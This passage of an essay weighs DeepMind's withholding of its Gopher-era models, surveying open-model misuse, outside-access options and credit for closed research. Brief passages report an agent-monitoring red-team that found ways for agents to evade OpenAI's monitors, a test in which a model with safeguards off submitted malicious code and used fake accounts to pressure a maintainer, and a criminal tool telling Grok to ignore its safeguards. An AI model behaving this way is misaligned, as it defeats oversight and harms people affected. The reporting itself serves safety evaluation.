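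Public attention can also speed up a field, and attention depends on whether people can try a model. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1% to 2% of their later peak for six weeks after OpenAI published the paper in May 2020, then rose sharply in July, when people with early access began posting examples of what it could do. Irving said that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push" to the work at DeepMind that led to Gopher. A public chatbot might therefore have sped up the competition more than a quiet release of weights to academics.

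### Misuse of open models

People misused open language models, but the best-known early cases were fairly small. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J on years of posts from 4chan's most hateful board, then used bots running the model to write about 15,000 posts there in one day. In 2023 the security company SlashNext described WormGPT, a tool sold to criminals for writing fraudulent emails. Its seller said it was based on GPT-J. GPT-J is far smaller than Gopher and was already public when DeepMind announced Gopher.

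These cases show that some people will remove whatever restraint a model has. They don't show how much harm the models added, since people were already posting abuse and sending fraudulent emails without them. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) called this added harm the marginal risk, and found that existing research was insufficient to measure it for many kinds of misuse. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded the same year that there was too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, and recommended monitoring the risks.

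A company that runs its model on its own computers can search its records for misuse and report what it finds, but nobody keeps such records for a downloaded model. A lack of reported cases is therefore only weak evidence that open models are safe.

Keeping the weights private doesn't prevent misuse either. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two newer versions of WormGPT. One used Mixtral, an open-weight model, and the other used xAI's Grok through its interface and instructed it to ignore its safeguards. That November, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic was able to cut off access by banning the accounts, which it couldn't have done if the group had downloaded the model.

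The clearest serious harm from open weights has come from image generators, which people have used to make sexual images of children. The fears of 2021 about text models of Gopher's ability now look exaggerated, though DeepMind couldn't have known that at the time. The record of such weak models is poor evidence of how risky it would be to release the strongest models of 2026.

### What DeepMind could have offered instead

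A developer can let outsiders study a model without publishing all its weights at once. Other companies had tried several ways of doing this by the time of Sparrow or soon after:

| Option | Early example | Gopher and Chinchilla | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release, starting with smaller or safer versions | GPT-2, 2019 | Not offered | Not offered |
| Query interface | GPT-3, 2020 | Not offered | Private beta considered |
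| Access for vetted researchers | OPT-175B, 2022 | No known programme | No known programme |
| Outside evaluators before release | GPT-4, 2022 to 2023 | No known case | No known case |

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, monitoring for misuse between releases. By the final release, it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. DeepMind could have released its six Gopher models the same way, stopping at the first size that raised concerns.

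A query interface lets a model's owner limit use and block abusers, but the owner can also block critics. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to suspend or sue researchers who test their models in good faith, because the usual terms of service discouraged such work. Interfaces that return more information can also leak part of the model. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2024) recovered an entire layer of weights from two small OpenAI models for less than $20, using the probabilities the interface revealed. This risk is a reason to limit detailed access, and such limits are easier to enforce on a few known researchers than on the public.

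Vetting works badly if approved researchers then receive a copy of the model, as Meta learned when LLaMA leaked. The alternative is to keep the weights on the owner's computers and let researchers send their experiments there. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led from Northeastern University, now offers this kind of remote access to large open models, letting users read and change a model's internal activity. A similar service for Chinchilla would have taken some engineering work, but it could have let outsiders repeat the attention-head experiments.

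OpenAI also invited more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. One group, which later became METR, checked whether the model could copy itself and gather resources. The group couldn't fine-tune GPT-4 and didn't have the final version, so its findings might not have held for the released model.

DeepMind let outsiders influence the tests in a few ways. It ran Gopher on 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a public collection with contributions from researchers at many institutions. DeepMind itself gave the model the questions and scored the answers. Paid raters talked to Sparrow directly, on tasks that DeepMind had set. Ethan Perez, who was also at New York University, had access because he worked on the project.

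Sparrow came closest to a wider release. In January 2023 Hassabis told Time that DeepMind was considering a "private beta", a trial for invited users, that year. He said it wanted more time to work on features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources. DeepMind never announced that the trial took place. Google launched Bard to the public in March 2023 with a version of LaMDA, and Google DeepMind then turned to a new family of models, Gemini. A private beta would have let outsiders test only Sparrow's behaviour, and only if DeepMind had invited people who wanted to test it.

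### Outside access by 2026

Outside testing has become more common since then. In June 2023 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised the British government early or priority access to their models for safety research. In December 2025 Google DeepMind expanded its partnership with the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and agreed to share proprietary models and data for joint research. These agreements concern newer models and a government partner, so they don't help an academic who wants to test Gopher.

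Some evaluators can now examine a company's internal systems. One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents (METR, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, October 2026). They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. They also found that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI has since started monitoring all such runs for its most capable models.

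This is good evidence against relying on insiders alone. OpenAI's staff had all the advantages that Perez and colleagues listed, and two visitors still found important gaps. The visitors needed deep access that a public interface would not have given them.

Outside testing also carries risks. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off and a live internet connection. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted. A laboratory that gives outsiders a model without safeguards has to contain it as carefully as it would in its own tests.

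This access still depends largely on the companies' consent. Dario Amodei (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that US law require outside testing and place evaluators inside the leading laboratories. His plan would also let the government block risky training and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are meant to restrain.

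Permanent evaluators could check claims about a model that a company never intends to release, which nobody could do for Gopher. But they would probably spend their time on dangerous capabilities and security. A researcher who wanted to study how toxicity changes with model size, or how a model matches a multiple-choice answer to its letter, would still have to find an open model or persuade the company to help.

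## Whether results that stayed inside the laboratory deserve less credit

A research team can earn credit by being first, by doing something admirable, or by changing what happens afterwards. Keeping a model private doesn't alter who was first, but it can greatly reduce what other people do with a result. Counterfactual credit measures that effect. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, writes it as a subtraction:

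credit = value of the world with the contribution − value of the world without it

If a team publishes a technique one year before another team would have, it gets credit for one year of benefits, however long people use the technique. A result's replaceability is how soon someone else would have produced it. If five other groups were about to publish the same result, it was easy to replace and earns little credit.

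*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill: "What matters is not who does good but whether good is done." Parfit illustrates what follows from this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose you can save either one person's life or another person's arm. Somebody else will certainly save the life if you don't, but only you can save the arm. You should save the arm, because saving the life would benefit nobody in the sense that matters for your decision.

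### Priority and praise

Scientists usually give credit by a different rule, the priority rule. *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens, 2003) describes it as giving the reward to the first to make a discovery and nothing to everyone else working towards it, however close they were. *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2021) quotes a more exact version, in which rewards depend only on actual achievement, not on effort or talent, and only the first discovery of something is an achievement.

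A team that wins by one day takes everything under the priority rule. Its counterfactual credit is one day's worth of benefits.

The rule is less strict in practice. Kellogg Insight (2025) describes a study by Hill and Stein of more than 1,600 races between teams depositing results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of molecular structures. Teams that came second were only 2.6% less likely to publish, and their papers received 21% fewer citations over five years.

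A laboratory loses little priority by withholding a model. In 2025 outside researchers still credited Perez and colleagues as the first to use reinforcement learning for red teaming. In *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, Vale and Hyman divide priority into two steps, disclosure of a discovery and its validation by others. DeepMind disclosed its work by publishing its papers. Outsiders could then validate its methods, but not its figures for Gopher.

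Strevens defends the priority rule as a way of steering researchers towards the projects where they will do most good. His defence works best when later successes bring society little extra benefit, which is often not the case when the first success is a closed model. LLaMA came 11 months after Chinchilla and was roughly as capable, so it added little as a discovery, but it was very useful to outsiders because they could run it.

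Prestige depends on publicity as well as priority. Rubin and Schneider argue that it builds up as individual scientists credit whoever they associate with a discovery. Their example is a well-known model of how segregated neighbourhoods form. James Sakoda's version went back to a dissertation written twenty years before Thomas Schelling published his version, and it appeared in print one issue earlier in the same journal. Schelling then wrote a book that many more people could follow, and the model is now named after him. A famous laboratory can likewise get more prestige from a result than its effects justify, so citations and fame are weak evidence of counterfactual credit.

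We praise people for things like their skill, effort and motives. *The Normative Structure of Science* (Merton, 1942) discusses Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist who left important discoveries unpublished. People admire his talent, and perhaps his modesty, but disapprove of his silence. In the early 1770s he found out how the force between electric charges weakens with distance. Other physicists learned the law from Charles-Augustin de Coulomb, who published it in 1785, so Cavendish deserves almost no counterfactual credit for it, though he does deserve admiration for the experiment.

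### Dividing the credit for joint work

Much of the benefit from DeepMind's research came through other people, such as the groups that reran its red-teaming method or the Meta researchers who used its training advice to build LLaMA. Splitting the credit equally among everyone involved would be a mistake, and Parfit showed why with two stories about a hundred miners trapped in a flooding shaft.

In both stories, four people must stand on a platform to raise the lift and save a hundred miners. In one, five people are available, including you, but you could instead save ten other people elsewhere by yourself. If all five of you help the miners and share the credit equally, each of you is credited with saving twenty lives. That is more than ten, so by this count you should stay. But the other four can save the miners without you, so if you stay, the ten people die unnecessarily.

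In the other story, only four people are available, including you, and you could save fifty people elsewhere. Your equal share of the mine rescue is 25 lives, so on the equal-shares view you should leave to save the fifty, even though a hundred miners then die.

Parfit concluded that you should choose the act after which most lives are saved, whoever else helps to save them. When exactly four people are available, each counts as saving all hundred miners. Their credits add up to 400 lives, but Parfit did not consider this an objection, because each person saves the miners with the help of the others. By the same reasoning, Meta's work on LLaMA does not reduce DeepMind's credit for the training advice. That credit depends on how much later or worse LLaMA would have been without the advice.

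Counterfactual credits can't be added together. Suppose a result brings 2 points of benefit to the laboratory that produced it and 6 to outsiders who build on it. All 8 points would disappear without the laboratory, and 6 of them would disappear without the outsiders. If both parties report their counterfactual credit, they claim a total of 14 points for a benefit of 8.

Sempere prefers the Shapley value, which avoids this. If contributors arrive one at a time, each one's Shapley value is the amount it adds on arrival, averaged over every possible order. In the example, the laboratory adds 2 if it arrives first and 8 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is 5. The outsiders add nothing if they arrive first and 6 if they arrive second, so theirs is 3. The two values add up to 8, the total benefit. *Shapley values an introductory example* recommends the method because it prevents people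 from counting the same benefit twice.

But the Shapley value is a bad guide to decisions. With five possible rescuers at the mine, only the fourth to arrive makes a difference, so each has a one-in-five chance of adding a hundred lives and a Shapley value of 20. With four rescuers, the value is 25. Both values match the equal shares, so anyone who chose by them would make the same two mistakes. The Shapley value is better suited to dividing thanks or prize money once the work is done.

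The Shapley value also helps where counterfactual credit gives an odd answer. In a third version of Parfit's story, all five people stand on the platform and together save a hundred lives. Any one of them could have stayed at home without changing the outcome, so each earns zero counterfactual credit. Parfit's solution is to consider what the group does as well as what each member does. The Shapley value credits each rescuer with 20 lives.

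In 2021 and 2022 OpenAI, Google and DeepMind were all building systems that backed their answers with web sources. If DeepMind had dropped GopherCite, the other two would still have shown that the general idea could work, so DeepMind's counterfactual credit for that idea is small. If all three had dropped their projects, the idea would have been delayed. Low counterfactual credit for research on a popular topic can therefore mean that other teams were about to do the same work, not that the work was worthless.

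### The argument against closed results

The case for giving closed results less credit has four steps:

1. A result's counterfactual credit is the difference it made.
2. A result makes a difference only if somebody uses it.
3. People use and trust a result less when they can't get at the model behind it.
4. Closed results therefore deserve less counterfactual credit.

The first step of the argument is true by definition. Priority and praise have their own purposes, so this isn't the only kind of credit worth having, but the argument doesn't require it to be.

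The second step is true if "use" covers everything people do differently because of a result. Someone who read DeepMind's proof about contrast-consistent search and decided not to rely on the method used the proof without running a model. "Use" also has to include what the laboratory does with its own findings, since a result can make a difference there even if nobody outside uses it. For example, DeepMind built Sparrow partly on GopherCite and used automated red teaming to write some of the hostile questions for Sparrow's training.

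The third step is a claim about how people behave, and it holds best for work that a company keeps entirely secret. According to Nautilus' *The Public Cost of Private Science*, American businesses pay for nearly three quarters of the country's research and development, and academic scientists typically can't use the results. Heesen (2017) notes in *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* that only the original discoverer can build on unshared work, and everyone else has to repeat it first.

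DeepMind's work wasn't secret in that sense, so the third step applies to only part of what outsiders might have done, and that part differs from result to result. Outsiders could use its published ideas without the model weights. Anthropic didn't need Chinchilla to adapt Sparrow's rules, and several groups repeated the red-teaming method with public models. But outsiders couldn't use other models to check facts about one model, such as which phone numbers Gopher had memorised. Even where they could rebuild the missing pieces, the work involved could put them off.

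Trust is harder to assess. Bright and Heesen argue in *To be Scientific is to be Communist* (2023) that commercial research is often inferior to academic research as a source of knowledge. One possible reason comes from Merton, who doubted that scientists are more honest than other people and thought they commit little fraud because fellow experts can check their results. Results that nobody else can check lack this protection.

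But researchers sometimes trust closed results too much. They used the constants in DeepMind's scaling formula for two years before anyone published an explanation of what was wrong with them. DeepMind's reputation and the detail in its papers may have reassured readers who would have been more careful with an unknown group.

Merton's views seem at first to fully support giving less credit to results that stayed inside the laboratory. He described a norm among scientists that he called "communism": discoveries belong to everyone, and the discoverer keeps only recognition, roughly in proportion to what he or she has added to the common stock of knowledge. On this view, results that stay in the laboratory earn no recognition.

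However, Merton was writing about findings, and DeepMind did publish its findings. The weights are more like equipment. Astronomers who publish their observations have shared their findings even if they let nobody else use their telescope. The comparison works well for DeepMind's methods, which other people could try on their own models. It fails for claims about a particular model, such as Gopher. Other astronomers can observe the same star with their own telescopes, but Gopher is itself the object of study, and outside researchers can't examine it unless DeepMind gives them access.

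The conclusion that a closed result deserves less credit than an open one also assumes that both are equally hard to replace, which the four steps leave out. A closed result that nobody else could have produced for years may deserve more credit than an open one that would have appeared elsewhere a month later.

### A worked example

A simple formula shows how these things combine. Suppose that someone else would have produced the same result T years later. Until then, it is worth i points a year inside the laboratory and could be worth o points a year outside it. A share f of the outside value needs the weights. Then

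credit if open = T × (i + o)

credit if closed = T × (i + o × (1 − f))

Suppose i = 2 and o = 6. These numbers are made up, and nobody has measured the real ones. An open result then earns 8 points for each year it is ahead. If a quarter of the outside value needs the weights, a closed result earns 2 + 6 × 0.75 = 6.5 points a year, or 81% as much. If four fifths of it needs them, the closed result earns 2 + 6 × 0.2 = 3.2 points a year, or 40% as much.

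| Share of outside value that needs the weights (f) | Closed result, points per year | Counterfactual credit compared with open | Laboratory's Shapley value compared with open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 6.5 | 81% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 63% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 40% | 52% |
| 1 | 2 | 25% | 40% |

The last column treats all outsiders as one contributor. Withholding the weights reduces the laboratory's credit less by this measure, because the outsiders bear part of the loss. When f is 0.8, for instance, the laboratory's Shapley value falls from 5 to 2.6, and the outsiders' falls from 3 to 0.6.

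The credit a closed result deserves depends heavily on how much the result is tied to the particular unreleased model. That dependence should be low for a technique such as automated red teaming and high for an account of how Chinchilla's attention heads pick the letter of the right answer. Applying the same discount to every closed result would give the technique too little credit and the account of the attention heads too much.

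The formula covers only the weights, though outsiders sometimes needed something else more. They needed a table of training runs to check the scaling law and the ratings to check Sparrow's reward models. The formula could give each of these its own share of the outside value. A laboratory that released its ratings but kept its weights would then recover part of the lost credit.

One defence of closed research is that the laboratory used the results itself, perhaps to make products that millions of people rely on. The formula counts this inside value as i. With f at 0.8 and o at 6, a closed result earns 20% of the open credit if i is 0, 40% if i is 2, and 60% if i is 6.

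Still, the outside loss is 4.8 points a year in all three cases. A laboratory deserves credit for making good use of its own result, but it could usually have released the result too. Outsiders also have trouble judging how large i was. DeepMind never released Sparrow as a product and hasn't published enough about its later models to show how much Sparrow contributed to them, so a claim of large inside benefits deserves some doubt.

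### When being hard to replace makes up for being closed

Only a few companies could have trained a model like Gopher in 2020. If other people would therefore have needed years to reach the same findings, T is large, and a closed result from DeepMind could deserve more credit than an open one from a university. The example shows how much larger T has to be for that to be true.

An open result that someone else would have matched within a year earns 8 points. With f at 0.25, a closed result overtakes it if nobody else would have produced the same thing for about 15 months. With f at 0.8, the gap has to be two and a half years (2.5 × 3.2 = 8).

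This assumes that a result is worth as much in its third year as in its first, which is rarely true of research on language models. Suppose that interest fades steadily, so that a result loses about 39% of its yearly value each year. With v as the starting value per year, the credit becomes

v × (1 − e^(−0.5T)) / 0.5

An open result with a one-year lead now earns 6.3 points. With f at 0.25, a closed result needs a lead of about 16 months to match it, hardly more than before. With f at 0.8, it needs a lead of more than eight years, and it could never match an open result with a two-year lead, which earns 10.1 points. Even if nobody else ever produced it, the closed result would earn at most 6.4, because people would eventually lose interest in it.

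The argument from size is therefore sound in principle, but it has several weaknesses when applied to DeepMind.

Other large laboratories can do the work of a large laboratory that a university would struggle to replace. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all had strong models by 2022. Anthropic reported the effect of prompting on toxicity in the same year as DeepMind, and OpenAI's comparison of step-by-step and final-answer feedback followed DeepMind's by six months.

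The gap between two publications is only a rough guide to T, because T depends on what would have happened if DeepMind had never done the work, which nobody can observe. The second group may have finished sooner because it had read DeepMind's paper, or it may have finished later, or chosen another topic, because DeepMind had already published. Secrecy can also lengthen the gap by making competitors work out the missing details themselves. That delay shouldn't count in the laboratory's favour, because it doesn't lengthen T. If DeepMind had never done the work, there would have been no details to withhold.

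Finally, T and f tend to rise together. A finding that is hard to replace because it takes a huge model to produce often takes a huge model to use as well, as the attention-head study did when it came out. Techniques that work on small models are easy to use without the weights, but other people could also have invented them without a large laboratory. The advice to train smaller models on more text is one exception. It took over 400 training runs to establish, but anyone could follow it after reading the paper. Closed results like this have the best chance of earning high credit.

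### Results that nobody has checked

A result that outsiders can't check deserves less credit because it may be wrong, and a wrong result can waste people's time. But this effect is easy to exaggerate, since releasing a model only helps people notice a wrong result sooner.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a result is wrong. If it is right, it brings outsiders 6 points a year for three years when open, or 4.5 points a year when closed. If it is wrong, it costs them 2 points a year until someone finds the mistake, which takes six months if the result is open and two years if it is closed. The expected outside value is

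open: 0.8 × 18 − 0.2 × 2 × 0.5 = 14.2

closed: 0.8 × 13.5 − 0.2 × 2 × 2 = 10.0

The closed result is worth 70% as much as the open one. It would be worth 75% if there were no chance of a mistake, so the slower correction makes only a small difference here. It would matter more if mistakes were common or if people relied on the result for something expensive or dangerous, such as deciding that a model was safe to release. A mistake could then do far more than 2 points of harm a year.

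Discounting a result because the model behind it is private makes sense only until somebody checks the result. Once outsiders had repeated the red-teaming method on their own models, there was no reason to keep discounting it on those grounds. DeepMind should get less credit for the constants in its scaling formula, which were faulty, but no less for the broader finding about model size and training text. The people who found the mistake deserve credit for correcting it, and how much depends on how much longer it would have lasted without them.

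A claim that outsiders can't check, such as the 8% rate at which raters got Sparrow to break a rule, deserves less credit indefinitely, though not necessarily much less. DeepMind published many embarrassing results, including GopherCite's lower score in the retest, which is some evidence of honesty. Outsiders can reasonably trust such a figure from DeepMind more than one from a company that published only good news.

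### Judging the decision to withhold

A low score for a closed result doesn't show that DeepMind was wrong to withhold the model. Credit for a result depends on how the actual world differs from one in which nobody at DeepMind did the research. Judging the release decision requires a comparison with a world in which DeepMind did the same research and only what it released was different.

A result with a lead of one year and f at 0.8 would have been worth 8 points if DeepMind had released everything. Outsiders lost 4.8 of those points because DeepMind withheld the weights, which leaves 3.2. A critic can correctly say either that the closed result earned 3.2 points or that DeepMind produced something worth 8 and held back 4.8 of it.

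The result's 3.2 points already exclude the 4.8 lost because DeepMind kept the weights, so subtracting 4.8 again would count that loss twice. The total would be −1.6, which would mean the research left the world worse off. The same mistake is possible with trust. If f already accounts for the checks that outsiders couldn't run without the weights, there shouldn't be a separate deduction for slower correction.

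The formula also leaves out any harm that DeepMind prevented by withholding the weights. That harm affects whether DeepMind should have released them, but not how much credit the research deserves. If release would have caused 5 points of harm, DeepMind was right to keep the weights, and if it would have caused only 1, DeepMind should have released them, but the result earned 3.2 in both cases.

DeepMind also had options between publishing the weights and keeping the model entirely internal, such as letting outsiders send it questions. Suppose that this would have recovered 3 of the 4.8 points and caused almost no harm. Then even someone who thinks publishing the weights would have been reckless could fault DeepMind for not offering it. Whether the people who decided deserve blame is a separate question that depends on what they knew at the time.

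### Credit as a reward for sharing

Researchers want more credit, so giving it also affects what they do next. This could be a reason to give open results extra credit. Heesen has studied how such incentives work.

In Heesen's model, researchers race to finish a project with several stages. Whoever finishes a stage can publish it and take the credit, or keep it secret and start on the next stage before anyone else. In one example, two equally fast researchers race through two stages worth 16 points each, and the second stage takes a third as long as the first. If both always publish, each can expect 16 points.

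Now suppose that one of them, Ann, keeps the first stage secret if she finishes it first, while her rival Bob still publishes. Half the time Bob finishes first. He publishes and takes 16 points, and Ann has an even chance of winning the second stage, which is worth 8 points to her on average. The other half of the time Ann finishes first and secretly starts the quick stage while Bob is still on the slow one. She then has a three-in-four chance of finishing the whole project before Bob catches up, which earns her all 32 points. Otherwise Bob publishes the first stage and they compete evenly for the second, which is again worth 8 to her. Her average in this half is 0.75 × 32 + 0.25 × 8 = 26. Over both halves she can expect (8 + 26)/2 = 17 points, one more than if she published.

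Keeping quiet earns Ann more credit here because the easy second stage is worth as much as the hard first one. If both stages took equally long, the same calculation would give her only 14 points for keeping quiet, against 16 for publishing. Heesen proved more generally that researchers who want as much credit as possible will publish every stage if each stage earns credit in proportion to its difficulty, or if the early stages earn more than that.

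The last stage of an AI company's research is a product, which can earn far more than any paper. The model therefore predicts that companies will keep their results to themselves, as DeepMind increasingly did after ChatGPT's release. It explains less well why DeepMind published so much in 2022. The company's scientists probably wanted academic recognition too, and papers helped it recruit.

The model is better at explaining which parts DeepMind left out. Heesen cites surveys in which over 90% of scientists accepted that they should share their work, but notes that they share much less when the material is too small or too detailed to publish alone. A table of 400 training runs and a file of raters' judgements are examples. The Chinchilla paper won recognition without the table, so the team had little to gain by tidying and releasing the numbers. Heesen's remedy is to give credit for sharing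 such details.

The worked example suggests how large that credit should be. Releasing the missing material adds up to T × o × f points, so the people who prepare and release it should get that much credit, less any harm the release causes. It makes sense to record this separately from credit for the finding. Otherwise a brilliant closed study and a mediocre open one could get the same score, and nobody could tell from it which laboratory needed better research and which needed to share more.

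### Google without DeepMind

All these calculations depend on what would have happened without DeepMind. Google's own language researchers, who worked separately from DeepMind at the time, are obvious candidates to have done similar work with funding from the same parent company.

Google had released T5 and the Switch Transformer, but it withheld LaMDA and PaLM, the Google models closest to Gopher and Chinchilla in date and ability. So a Google version of Gopher would probably have stayed private too.

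The choice of baseline can greatly change the credit. Suppose Google would have reached the same result a year after DeepMind, and outsiders would otherwise have waited three years for an open equivalent from someone else. As before, i is 2 and o is 6.

| What Google would have done | Closed result, f = 0.25 | Closed result, f = 0.8 | Open result, f = 0.25 | Open result, f = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
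| Released an open version after a year, whatever DeepMind did | 6.5 | 3.2 | 8 | 8 |
| Published after a year but withheld the model | 6.5 | 3.2 | 11 | 17.6 |
| Released an open version after a year, but gave up the project because DeepMind had already done it | 3.5 | −6.4 | 8 | 8 |

If Google would have withheld its version, DeepMind's closed result earns the same credit, because it still only arrived a year before another closed result. But an open release by DeepMind would have been worth much more. With f at 0.8, it would have earned 8 points for the first year and 4.8 for each of the next two, when outsiders would otherwise have had only Google's closed version. The closed result then earns 18% of what an open one would have earned, instead of 40%.

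The last row shows how a closed result can do net harm. If DeepMind's work had led Google to abandon a project it would have released, outsiders would have got a closed result a year early and then waited two extra years for an open one. There is no sign that this happened. Google's later models suggest it had become more reluctant to release anything for reasons of its own, so the middle row is the most plausible.

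Even that row may overstate how well Google could have replaced DeepMind. Google had the computers to train a model like Gopher, but it might not have run the same safety experiments. DeepMind's researchers might have run them somewhere else. Geoffrey Irving, for example, had worked at OpenAI before joining DeepMind, and OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through an interface. If the red-teaming study had happened there, outsiders could at least have put the same questions to a similar model. DeepMind's research therefore looks easier to replace if the baseline assumes its researchers would have joined other laboratories rather than disappeared, and the research they did there might have been a little more open.

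DeepMind might defend its decision by pointing out that Google would have withheld the models anyway. One of Parfit's cases about group responsibility is relevant to this defense. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither person changes the outcome alone, but Parfit held that both act wrongly because together they kill him.

Outsiders needed only one company to release a strong model, so DeepMind could have ended the shortage of such models by itself. It therefore can't defend its decision by saying that the shortage would have continued anyway. The more certain it was that Google would keep its models private, the more useful a release by DeepMind would have been.
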